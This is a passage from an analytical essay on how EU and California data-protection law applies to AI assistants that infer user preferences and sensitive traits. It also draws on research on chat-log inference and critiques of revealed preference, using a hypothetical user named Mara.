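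In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The dispute was about whether a score could itself be a decision when someone else approved or refused the loan.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and here a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, the woman who was refused a loan could have been left without an explanation. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, could have said that it decided nothing and so owed her no explanation, and the bank could not have explained a score that it had not calculated.

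The judgment also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

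### Should Mara change jobs?

Suppose Mara asks the assistant whether to leave her job for one at a smaller company. The assistant has inferred that she likes blunt advice, worries about work and sleeps badly. It tells her to take the new job, and she does.

Nobody at the assistant's company read the answer before Mara did, so the process was solely automated. Whether the company made a decision is less clear, because Mara was the one who resigned, but its system did choose what to tell her. The Working Party accepts that automatically choosing which advert to show someone may be an Article 22 decision, and choosing what advice to give them seems to be the same kind of choice.

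The hard part is judging whether the effects are significant enough. The Working Party asks whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged impact on her, or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against her. A change of job would meet that description. However, the effect must be about as significant as a legal effect, such as losing a state benefit, and most targeted adverts fall well short of that, even when people buy the advertised product.

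According to the Working Party, whether an advert crosses the threshold depends on how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects and wants, how the advert reaches her, and whether it exploits a known vulnerability. For example, someone in financial difficulty may keep seeing adverts for expensive loans, sign up and fall further into debt. In Mara's case these factors conflict. She asked for advice and presumably wanted it to fit her, but the profile draws on three months of private messages and shows when she is exhausted and anxious, and so easiest to push.

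SCHUFA doesn't bring Mara's case within Article 22. In SCHUFA, a bank relied on the score, and the applicant bore the consequences with no say in the matter. Mara also bears the consequences, but she is the one relying on the answer, and she can ask the assistant for its reasons, talk to a friend or ignore the answer. People may follow an assistant's advice too readily, but that is quite different from a bank turning down almost everyone with a low score. A single answer about changing jobs is therefore probably not an Article 22 decision, and the choice of a blunt tone certainly isn't.

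Small changes to the product could alter that. If the company used Mara's chats to score how long she would stay in a job, and sold the score to a recruiter who rejected almost everyone with a low one, the case would match SCHUFA except for the kind of score. A subtler example is an assistant that searches for vacancies for her and leaves out the ones it predicts she would find stressful. Unlike advice, which she can read and reject, this filtering could stop her from applying for jobs because she wouldn't know they existed. The Working Party says that decisions denying someone an employment opportunity could be significant enough for Article 22, so it might well apply.

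Even if the right to human intervention applied to ordinary advice, it would be an imperfect remedy. To honour it, the company might need an employee to read Mara's messages about her work, her family and her sleep, and she might reasonably prefer that only the machine read them.

### California

The question is less open in California. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, protects inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting, among other things, preferences, psychological trends, behaviour and attitudes.

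The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concludes that consumers have a right to know what a business has inferred about them, including inferences it makes internally, unless the business can show that an exception applies. WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) explains that this right covers only inferences that a business draws from personal information and uses to create a profile of the consumer. Crowell & Moring's *California AG Interprets Inferences Under CCPA* (2022) adds that a business need not disclose trade secrets. If Mara lived in California, she could ask for the conclusion that she likes blunt answers, but perhaps not for the method that produced it.

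The Attorney General's examples of inferences are short labels, such as "homeowner" and "likely voter". Notes about Mara are inferences of the same sort. The statute defines an inference broadly, as information or data derived from other information or data, so a user vector probably counts too. But the right to know concerns inferences that a business holds, so it would do little for Mara if the assistant made an inference and discarded it minutes later. The Act also exempts aggregate information about consumers, so a shared reward model may be exempt if nobody can recover individuals' data from it.

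California regulates automated decisions separately, as the EU does. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 implement rights to opt out of automated decision-making technology and to obtain information about it. The National Law Review says they apply to significant decisions in areas such as employment, finance, housing and education. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes an exception where a human reviewer understands the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the result.

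Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the final version dropped a proposal to impose these duties on a business just because it profiles consumers for behavioural advertising. Advice to Mara about her job would therefore probably fall outside California's decision rules as well, but a recruiter's automatic rejection of her would probably fall within them.

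### Duties, not a ban

In the EU, the GDPR's general rules, including the need for a legal basis, apply to every stage of profiling Mara. The company must tell her clearly that it is profiling her. The Working Party regards inferred data as new personal data, so the company's duties cover the note that she likes blunt answers as well as the log it was inferred from. Mara can see and correct the data the company holds about her, and stricter rules may apply if an inference reveals something like her health. If profiling is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must assess its effects.

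If the company relies on its legitimate interests to profile Mara, she can object for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The Working Party stresses that the company must prove those grounds, and that its original case for profiling her is not enough. If the company uses the profile for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason.

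A company would gain little by proving that its system is not profiling. Mara's log would still be personal data, so the company would need a legal basis for using it, would have to be open about that use, and could keep no more data than it needs. To take the log outside the GDPR, the company would have to make sure that nobody, including the company itself, could realistically tell the log was hers. It could then no longer use the log to give Mara the blunt answers she likes.

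## How much do inferred preferences reveal about sensitive traits, and does the law protect them?

An assistant that tries to learn only how Mara likes to be spoken to may also learn something about her politics, health or religion, because people's tastes are often correlated with these traits. The GDPR restricts the use of special category data, which includes data about all three, much more tightly than the use of other personal data.

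### Why preferences leak

In the example with two types of user, Mara picked the blunt draft three times, and the probability that she belongs to the blunt type rose from 50% to 89%. Suppose that 60% of the blunt type hold some political view, such as support for lower taxes, and that only 20% of the gentle type do. Before Mara chose anything, the probability that she held the view was

0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 40%

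After her three choices it is

0.89 × 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.20 ≈ 56%

Mara has never mentioned taxes. The system has no field for politics, and its designers may not have given the subject a thought.

Even if the assistant became certain that Mara was the blunt type, that single preference would raise its estimate that she holds the view to only 60%. Leakage becomes serious when the assistant combines several preferences. Mara's choices moved the odds that she holds the view from 2:3 to 5:4, which multiplies them by 1.875. If the assistant learned three more things about her tastes, each as informative as the first and none overlapping with the others, the estimate would climb to 70%, then 81%, then 89%. Real preferences overlap a good deal, so the estimate would climb more slowly, but a three-month log contains far more than four clues.

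Inferring Mara's politics still requires knowing that the blunt type leans one way politically. A company could easily find this out, because some of its users will have mentioned their politics in their messages. It could train a small model to predict those users' politics from their user vectors, and then run it on Mara's. With a written profile, this step may be unnecessary, because a language model has already learned associations between kinds of people and what they like, and will apply them to anyone whose profile it is given.

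The 60% and 20% figures are invented, and the real links may be weaker. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, labels such as political affiliation and ethnicity did not help a small model match people's values. If this is because those traits are only weakly correlated with values, then values should also be a poor guide to the traits. But the small model may just have made poor use of the labels.

### What researchers have recovered from logs

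Kosinski and colleagues predicted private traits from Facebook Likes in 2013, and ten years later Staab and colleagues had language models guess personal attributes from Reddit posts. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) point out that older methods of inferring such traits usually needed large labelled datasets and a purpose-built classifier, whereas anybody can now use an off-the-shelf model.

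Their own study used adverts, which people had neither written nor chosen. It gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the more than 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers, and asked the model to infer six traits, including party preference, education and employment status. The model did better than guesses based on census figures and at least as well as human judges, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. Meta had removed the option to target adverts by political belief, health, religion or sexual orientation in 2022, but its delivery system still learned which people responded to which adverts, and the model could infer traits from the resulting pattern. Similarly, if an assistant fits its replies to Mara, a person who reads only the replies could perhaps infer her traits.

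*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for chatbot logs. Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. Most of it was about work, habits, moods or whereabouts, but 3.9% of those messages concerned physical health, 3.0% religion and 1.5% political views.

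Zaman and Garimella then tested whether removing such statements protects people. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and the researchers deleted those messages. They then asked the same model to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how often the model is right when it assigns someone to a group with what share of the group's members it finds.

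| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model settled on the right gender or country, the first 5% of a person's history was typically enough. The country score is less surprising than it looks, because Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese, and Zaman and Garimella are inconsistent about whether they deleted place names or only counted them. The language model barely beat the conventional classifier on age.

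The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to infer that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English lived in the United States. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, recognised only about half of the Pakistani users as Pakistani, and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A model like this can therefore reveal the traits of people who fit its assumptions while misclassifying people who don't. If Mara spends her days debugging software, an assistant of this kind may well infer that she is a man.

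None of those three traits is special category data, since the law covers ethnic origin but not country of residence. The evidence on protected traits is thinner. Zaman and Garimella also tested religion for 212 of the Indian users, and the model scored 0.71 from ChatGPT logs and 0.83 from YouTube searches. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and in a group with that make-up, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71. Voting preference was harder to predict, with a best score of 0.52. Chatbot logs evidently reveal a lot about people, but these figures don't establish that a model can reliably infer someone's religion or vote from a log that mentions neither.

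### What ChatGPT wrote down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT saved to its memory from users' conversations. The study covered 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their GDPR right of access to get their data from OpenAI and then donated it. The researchers found 2,050 saved notes across 65 of the 80 histories.

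ChatGPT initiated 96% of the notes itself, and only 4% followed a request to remember something. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store". The examples they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It probably didn't miss enough to change the finding that ChatGPT initiated most of the notes.

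The researchers gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label the notes. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, most often about health. Of the participants with saved notes, 54% had at least one that contained special category data. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive details unless a user asks it to.

These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with them 74% of the time on average, so a figure as low as 7% could be well off in either direction. The 28% is certainly too low legally, because any note stored under somebody's account is personal data. GPT-4o also worked from the text of the regulation without the court rulings on deduction, so it may have missed notes that reveal a trait only indirectly.

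Dash and colleagues also found psychological content in 52% of the notes, and GPT-4o agreed with the human labels for this category 93% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of these notes recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Others were more personal, such as one recording that a user feared failure, particularly in big career decisions, and another that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family.

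According to GPT-4o, which again agreed closely with human checkers, 77% of the notes only restated or summarised what the user had written. Another 14% followed logically from it, and the rest had little or no support. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. The study covers only notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations, so it doesn't measure how much more the newer background process infers when it reads across past chats.

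Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites users' questions to reveal less about them. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged nearly all the rewritten versions to be less tied to the user. But somebody who asks how to quit cannabis probably wants to quit, and a system that keeps a log can still infer this even though the user no longer states it. Zaman and Garimella found the same weakness in anonymised logs.

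### How deduction came to count

Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and some other traits, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not specify whether data reveal a trait that has to be inferred from them. The CJEU settled this in 2022 in OT, a case from Lithuania.

Lithuanian law required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but if a man names another man as his partner, any reader can infer something about both men's sexual orientation.

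The CJEU held that publishing the partner's name counted as processing special category data, even though the name disclosed sexual orientation only indirectly. The GDPR protects data "revealing" some sensitive traits and data "concerning" others, including sexual orientation. The Court acknowledged that "concerning" seems to require a closer link between the data and the trait, but declined to protect some traits less than others because of a choice of word. It noted that the GDPR's own definition of health data uses "reveal", and reasoned that the protection would not be effective if it excluded data that disclose a trait indirectly.

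In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU applied the rule to shopping. A German pharmacist used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A competitor sued, arguing that customers first had to consent to the use of their health data. Customers gave a name, an address and an order, and some were presumably buying for someone else. The Court still held that the orders were health data. It was enough that the medicines were meant for the customer "with a certain degree of probability", and if they were for another person, the order might reveal that person's health instead. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the Court went against the opinion of its Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a ruling to the judges.

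The most important part of the judgment for preference learning is paragraph 87, where the CJEU followed its earlier ruling in Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt and held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its model is often wrong, or that it only wanted to learn what tone Mara likes. If the system wrongly infers that she is Catholic, the company has still processed data about her religion.

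### Where the rule stops

In *Case C-474/24* (2026), the CJEU's Grand Chamber showed that those judgments do not quite cover all data from which a clever enough reader could guess a protected trait. The case is usually called NADA Austria, after the country's anti-doping agency.

Four athletes objected to having their bans published online. An anti-doping agency listed their names, their sports, the rules they had broken and the length of each ban. A separate committee issued press releases that also named the banned substance. The athletes argued, among other things, that the published information was health data.

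In paragraphs 64 to 68 the Court repeated that indirect disclosure is enough to make information health data. But a notice that mentions neither the substance nor its type does not, in principle, link the ban to anybody's health, and naming the substance is generally not enough either. The notice can become health data if the name, combined with other information about the athlete, lets a reader deduce something about the athlete's past, present or future health. The Court's example is an athlete who took the substance for a medical condition without applying for the exemption that the rules allow. The Court left the Austrian court to check whether any such circumstances applied to these four athletes.

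A banned substance in an athlete's blood must change the odds that the athlete is healthy at least slightly, but the Court evidently didn't think a slight change was enough. It named no percentage, though the two later judgments give some idea of the range. Someone who orders a hay fever remedy probably has hay fever or lives with someone who does, whereas someone who fails a drugs test may be perfectly healthy.

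Mara's preference for blunt drafts looks much more like the failed drugs test. It moves the estimate of her politics from 40% to 56%, still close to even, so on its own it probably isn't special category data. But the company holds it together with three months of messages, and the CJEU expressly allowed for data that become revealing in combination.

### What that means for Mara's data

Mara's messages are easy to classify. She has told the assistant that she sleeps badly, which is health data under the GDPR because the definition covers information about a person's physical or mental health from any source. If she also asks about her mother's diabetes, that is health data about her mother. A note that she sleeps badly and worries about work is health data too, like the messages it came from, but a note that she likes direct answers is not.

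There is a close precedent for a company that actually calculates the 56% and stores it. noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), a commentary by a privacy campaign group, describes how the Austrian postal service used location data and other information to estimate which party people might vote for, and sold their addresses for that party's mailings. Its final penalty was €16 million. Like Mara's assistant, the postal service didn't know how anyone voted. A company that writes down a guess about a named person's politics can hardly argue that the guess isn't about political opinions.

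A user vector is harder to classify. It reveals Mara's politics only to someone who can decode it, but the company is well placed to do so because it has the model behind the vector, along with the vectors and messages of many other users. If the company could predict politics well from the vector, the vector seems to meet the Court's test when the company holds it, even if the company never makes the prediction.

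Zaman and Garimella, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, write that laws like the GDPR offer "virtually no protection against inferred data". Since OT and the cases that followed it, that is too pessimistic about the traits listed in Article 9, but it is closer to the truth about other traits, such as income, age and gender. Loneliness and fear of failure aren't listed either, unless they amount to a health condition. A profile that records when Mara is tired and easily swayed could do her more harm than one that records her trade union, but only the second is certain to have special protection. For the first, she has to rely on the GDPR's general rules.

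### Are values "philosophical beliefs"?

The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes religious and philosophical beliefs, which raises a difficulty for systems that try to learn what a person values. The GDPR does not define a philosophical belief. A value seems to differ from a belief, because a value is a priority and a belief is a view about what is true or right. Two people can care equally about security, one from religious conviction and the other because she grew up poor, and a score for security would not show the difference.

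The European Court of Human Rights has drawn a similar line. It interprets a different treaty, but its approach gives some idea of where a court might set the threshold. In Campbell and Cosans (1982), two mothers in Scotland objected to corporal punishment at their sons' schools. The court accepted their objection as a philosophical conviction and said that a conviction, unlike an opinion, must reach a certain level of seriousness, coherence and importance.

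By that standard, "likes blunt answers" is far from a philosophical belief. "Cares more about honesty than comfort" is nearer, but it could simply describe Mara's temperament. "Thinks it wrong to lie even to spare someone's feelings" is a moral position with a long history in philosophy, and a system that describes users in words could easily write it from the same log. Under Lindenapotheke, it would make no difference if that description of her were quite wrong.

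A profile can also reveal a belief that it doesn't contain. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's questionnaire produces scores for 19 values, and an unusual combination, such as a very high score for tradition with a very low one for pleasure, might suggest a religious upbringing or a conservative vote. The rule on deduction would then apply whether or not values count as beliefs. It is unclear how often such inferences would be reliable. Politics and ethnicity did so little to help a model match people's values that the scores may reveal less than one would expect.

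Bare value scores probably do not reveal philosophical beliefs in most cases, but written explanations of those scores probably do so often. This is awkward for designers because text is the form of profile that Mara can most easily read and correct, but also the one most likely to state a protected belief outright. A system that tried to record why she holds her values, as well as how she ranks them, would be even more likely to fall under Article 9.

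### The narrower rule that the Commission dropped

In November 2025, a draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's plan to simplify EU digital laws, leaked. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) explains that the draft would have kept special protection only for data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait "in relation to a specific data subject".

The Commission explained its reasoning in a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law). It considered a prohibition proportionate only where processing could create significant risks. For most of the listed traits, it saw no such risk where somebody could work out the trait only by comparing, cross-referencing or deducing, or where the result did not concern a particular person "with certainty". It thought the GDPR's general rules would be enough in those cases. Genetic and biometric data would have kept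 their existing protection.

noyb replied that this was an attempt to overturn the CJEU while claiming to clarify the law, and pointed out that the recital takes wording from OT and reverses its effect. Its better argument concerns who would lose. A person who announces that she has cancer would keep the protection of Article 9, while a person who keeps her illness to herself would lose it as soon as a company worked it out. The people who hide a trait are usually the ones with most reason to fear its disclosure. noyb gives the example of a woman who lost a pregnancy that she had never mentioned online. Advertising systems had deduced the pregnancy, and then went on showing her products for a child of the age hers would have been.

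That case is also evidence against the recital's claim about certainty. The system's conclusion was uncertain, and it hurt her because it was false by then.

For AI assistants, the change would have mattered less than either side suggested where users state sensitive facts outright, as people do with chatbots, and more where the system infers them. Mara's messages about her sleep would reveal her health directly on almost any reading. So would most of the sensitive notes in ChatGPT's memory if, like the notes in general, they mainly restate what users wrote. The change would have removed protection from whatever the system infers, including the estimate of Mara's politics and anything hidden in a user vector. That category will grow as assistants rely less on what users tell them and more on inference.

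The final proposal, published on 19 November 2025, dropped the narrower definition of special category data and kept the existing one (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the EDPB, Anu Talus, said that she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). In IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, the lawyer Ruth Boardman describes the leaked version as a step back from the "inference-based rule" of Lindenapotheke. That rule still stands, and the Court reaffirmed it in NADA Austria in July 2026.

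### Is everything sensitive now?

The worry behind the leaked draft remains, because if a possible deduction is enough, it is hard to see where sensitive data end. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns traders that orders for halal or kosher food, political merchandise or ordinary over-the-counter products may all count as sensitive data, and accepts that the case law leaves companies somewhat uncertain. The same reasoning could cover a bookshop's records of what its customers read, or a map app's records of who goes to a mosque on Fridays or a clinic on Tuesdays.

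Language models make the worry worse, because what can be inferred from data depends on the model used to analyse them. A list of someone's film ratings might reveal nothing sensitive today, but next year's model might infer their sexual orientation from it. A company's data could then become special category data without the company having changed anything. And if nearly all data become sensitive, the category no longer picks out the data that deserve more care than the rest. Users would also get so many requests for explicit consent that they would stop reading them.

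One reply is that NADA Austria already limits what counts as sensitive data. A weak statistical association is not enough, and a court has to look for a real link between the data and the trait in the circumstances of the case. Under that test, the bookshop's sale of a single novel would not count, and Mara's blunt drafts probably wouldn't either. The limit is less help to a company with a long log, because the judgment also requires courts to consider data in combination, and combining the entries is what makes a log revealing.

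Another reply is that the rule's broad scope matches what the data can reveal. If anyone with a good model can learn people's religion and health from a log, treating the log as harmless would be a legal fiction. noyb adds that in its own practice it has hardly ever seen data reveal a sensitive trait directly, and that people complain about what others manage to find out. On that view, Article 9 would rarely apply if it covered only direct disclosure.

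That is persuasive about harm, but it doesn't address the complaint about uncertainty. Lindenapotheke makes a company's purpose irrelevant to whether Article 9 applies. The Court had a reason, because if data can reveal a trait, a thief, a new owner or a government may use them to infer it even if the company never does. But this means that careful and careless companies start out under the same strict rule. It would be more natural to apply that rule to the act of inferring a trait, so that Article 9 wouldn't cover a company that never looks for its users' politics.

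The objection has less force for an assistant like Mara's than for a bookshop. Dash and colleagues found saved notes for 65 people, and 35% of those people had health information in their notes. Users of such products routinely ask about symptoms, money troubles and marriages. A company that keeps three months of these conversations should expect to hold special category data under any sensible definition, however narrow.

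The main difficulty with the broad rule arises when the company tries to build a profile that leaves out sensitive traits. To check whether Mara's user vector reveals her politics, it would have to test its vectors against the politics of users who have disclosed theirs. Running that test would mean processing data about political opinions, so the company would need an exception under Article 9 to run it, before knowing whether the vectors themselves require one.

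## Does behaviour show what a person values?

A profile can also be false, which is a different fault from being intrusive. The two complaints can even conflict, since a profile that described Mara perfectly would be the most intrusive one possible. Suppose that after three months of blunt drafts, the assistant notes that Mara "cares more about honesty than comfort". If the note is wrong, keeping it secret and secure won't help her, because the assistant will still base its advice on it.

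The claim that behaviour shows what a person values rests on revealed preference, an idea that economists and philosophers have criticised for half a century. Most of their criticisms apply to chat logs as well as to shopping.

### One choice, several motives

The best-known critic, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, complained in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn what people want by asking them and underestimated how hard it is to learn it by watching them. His *Rational Fools* (1977) described motives that may not be apparent from a single choice.

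A person may make a choice out of plain self-interest, sympathy or commitment. In sympathy, someone else's welfare affects your own. Sen's example, which Peacock (2019) quotes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, is feeling sick because you know others are being tortured. In commitment, you act because you think you should, even if you would be no worse off for doing nothing. Peacock argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for choosing, not in the benefit she expects. Someone who observes only the choice can't see that reason.

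Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, so the second asks what the problem is, since the first now has it. If the first boy had chosen, an observer would have recorded a preference for the small apple. His annoyance shows that he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of politeness.

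Suppose Mara asks the assistant every Friday to help her plan a Sunday visit to her mother. She may enjoy the visits, or she may find her mother's loneliness upsetting and feel better after going. She may think a daughter ought to go, even though she would much rather stay at home. Or she may have gone every Sunday for ten years and no longer think about it. The log would be the same in all four cases, and "values family" would be a natural note for each. A change in circumstances could reveal the difference. If her mother moved somewhere with plenty of company, Mara might visit less if she had been going out of sympathy, but if she had been going out of duty, she would continue and might be glad of permission to stop.

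An assistant might hope to spot such cases by looking for inconsistent choices. The weak axiom of revealed preference was meant to test for this, but Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you in for tea and you accept. Had he offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have gone home. These choices violate the axiom, because adding an option you don't want has reversed your choice between the other two. But they make sense, because you would have learned something about your host from the offer of cocaine.

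### Two opposite goals, one log

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) goes further than Sen's examples. It proves that behaviour alone cannot show what a person values, even if an observer knows exactly how she would act in every situation. The proof models a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, with all her biases and mistakes included. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner.

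The standard choice model shows the problem on a small scale. Add a number, β, for how well Mara's choices follow her wants:

P(blunt draft) = σ(β × (*r*(blunt) − *r*(gentle)))

Suppose she wants bluntness, so the blunt draft's reward is 1.39 points higher, and suppose β is 1. She then picks the blunt draft 80% of the time. Now suppose she wants gentleness, so the difference is −1.39, but she tends to pick the draft she will like less, so β is −1. The minus signs cancel, and she again picks the blunt draft 80% of the time. Any log of her choices is equally probable under both accounts, so another thousand choices would not favour either one.

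Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second account, silly as it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person, and reversing the goal and the planner together takes very little extra code. (This depends on the programming language, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable one.) Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as one in which Mara wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. A realistic account would have to specify how strongly each of her biases affects her, so it would probably be longer.

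Opposite goals can also fit the same behaviour when a person is acting sensibly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold both tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he does hold them.

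Mara's log could easily contain something similar. At one in the morning, several nights a week, she opens the assistant and goes over the next day's work. She may want to be well prepared and be using these sessions effectively to do it, or she may want to stop thinking about work and sleep, but struggle to do so. An assistant that believed the first explanation would offer her a nightly briefing, which would make it even harder for her to stop if the second were true.

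In practice, people work out what others want and often agree about it. Watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would probably be enough to tell what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that such judgements rely on shared assumptions about what people are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these assumptions normative because nobody can learn them from behaviour alone. Asking Mara doesn't remove the need for them, because her answer is also behaviour, and believing it assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

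Behaviour can still support some inferences. The inference from the blunt drafts assumes only that people tend to pick what they like, which is safe enough for setting a tone. Any conclusion about the late nights depends entirely on whether the designer assumes that Mara is doing what she wants.

### Potato chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she is hoping that someone will take it away. If she had eaten a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably be right.

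In their model each user has two selves. The impulsive one reacts to whatever is in front of it, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to visit at all, knowing that it may get stuck there. Four numbers describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self.
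- *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

On average, if the user visits,

items seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the items she is glad to see. The second covers those she sees after she would rather have left, when she gains nothing and loses the time. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results look like this:

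| The feed | *q* | *p* | Items seen | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To begin with | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Content that interests her for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish content | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Content more moreish still | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Beyond that point | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third. In both, a change to the feed raised the number of items from two to three, but one change made her better off and the other made her worse off. If the company keeps making changes that lengthen visits, it reaches the fourth row, where she uses the product most and gets nothing from it, and after one more step she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the damage comes from misreading them, not from greed.

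They allow that a moderate amount of moreish content can leave the user better off if it is also more valuable. They also take it for granted that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. That is plausible for potato chips, but less so for someone who, on reflection, would deny herself all fun.

An assistant that learned from the length of Mara's conversations could make the same error. Choosing between two drafts is more deliberate than scrolling, but she might still pick one on impulse because it flatters her.

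### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) provides the best evidence on how far engagement departs from what people say they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm picked tweets by predicting replies, retweets, lingering and other engagement. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

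Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the tweets in the chronological list, a very small difference. (The SD measures how widely the ratings vary, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 SD a small effect.) They rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological list's. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Readers felt slightly worse about the other side afterwards. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

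This is weaker evidence against behaviour than it may seem, because the chronological list also reflects users' behaviour in choosing whom to follow. The study therefore compares slow, deliberate behaviour with the quick, constant kind. The quick kind was a marginally better guide to what people said they wanted from tweets in general, but a worse guide for political tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and Milli and colleagues studied only one period.

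The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting lists were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but largely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote, since there were only twenty to choose from and half had been picked for engagement. Still, asking people what they want seems to introduce its own distortions.

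### The circumstances behind a choice

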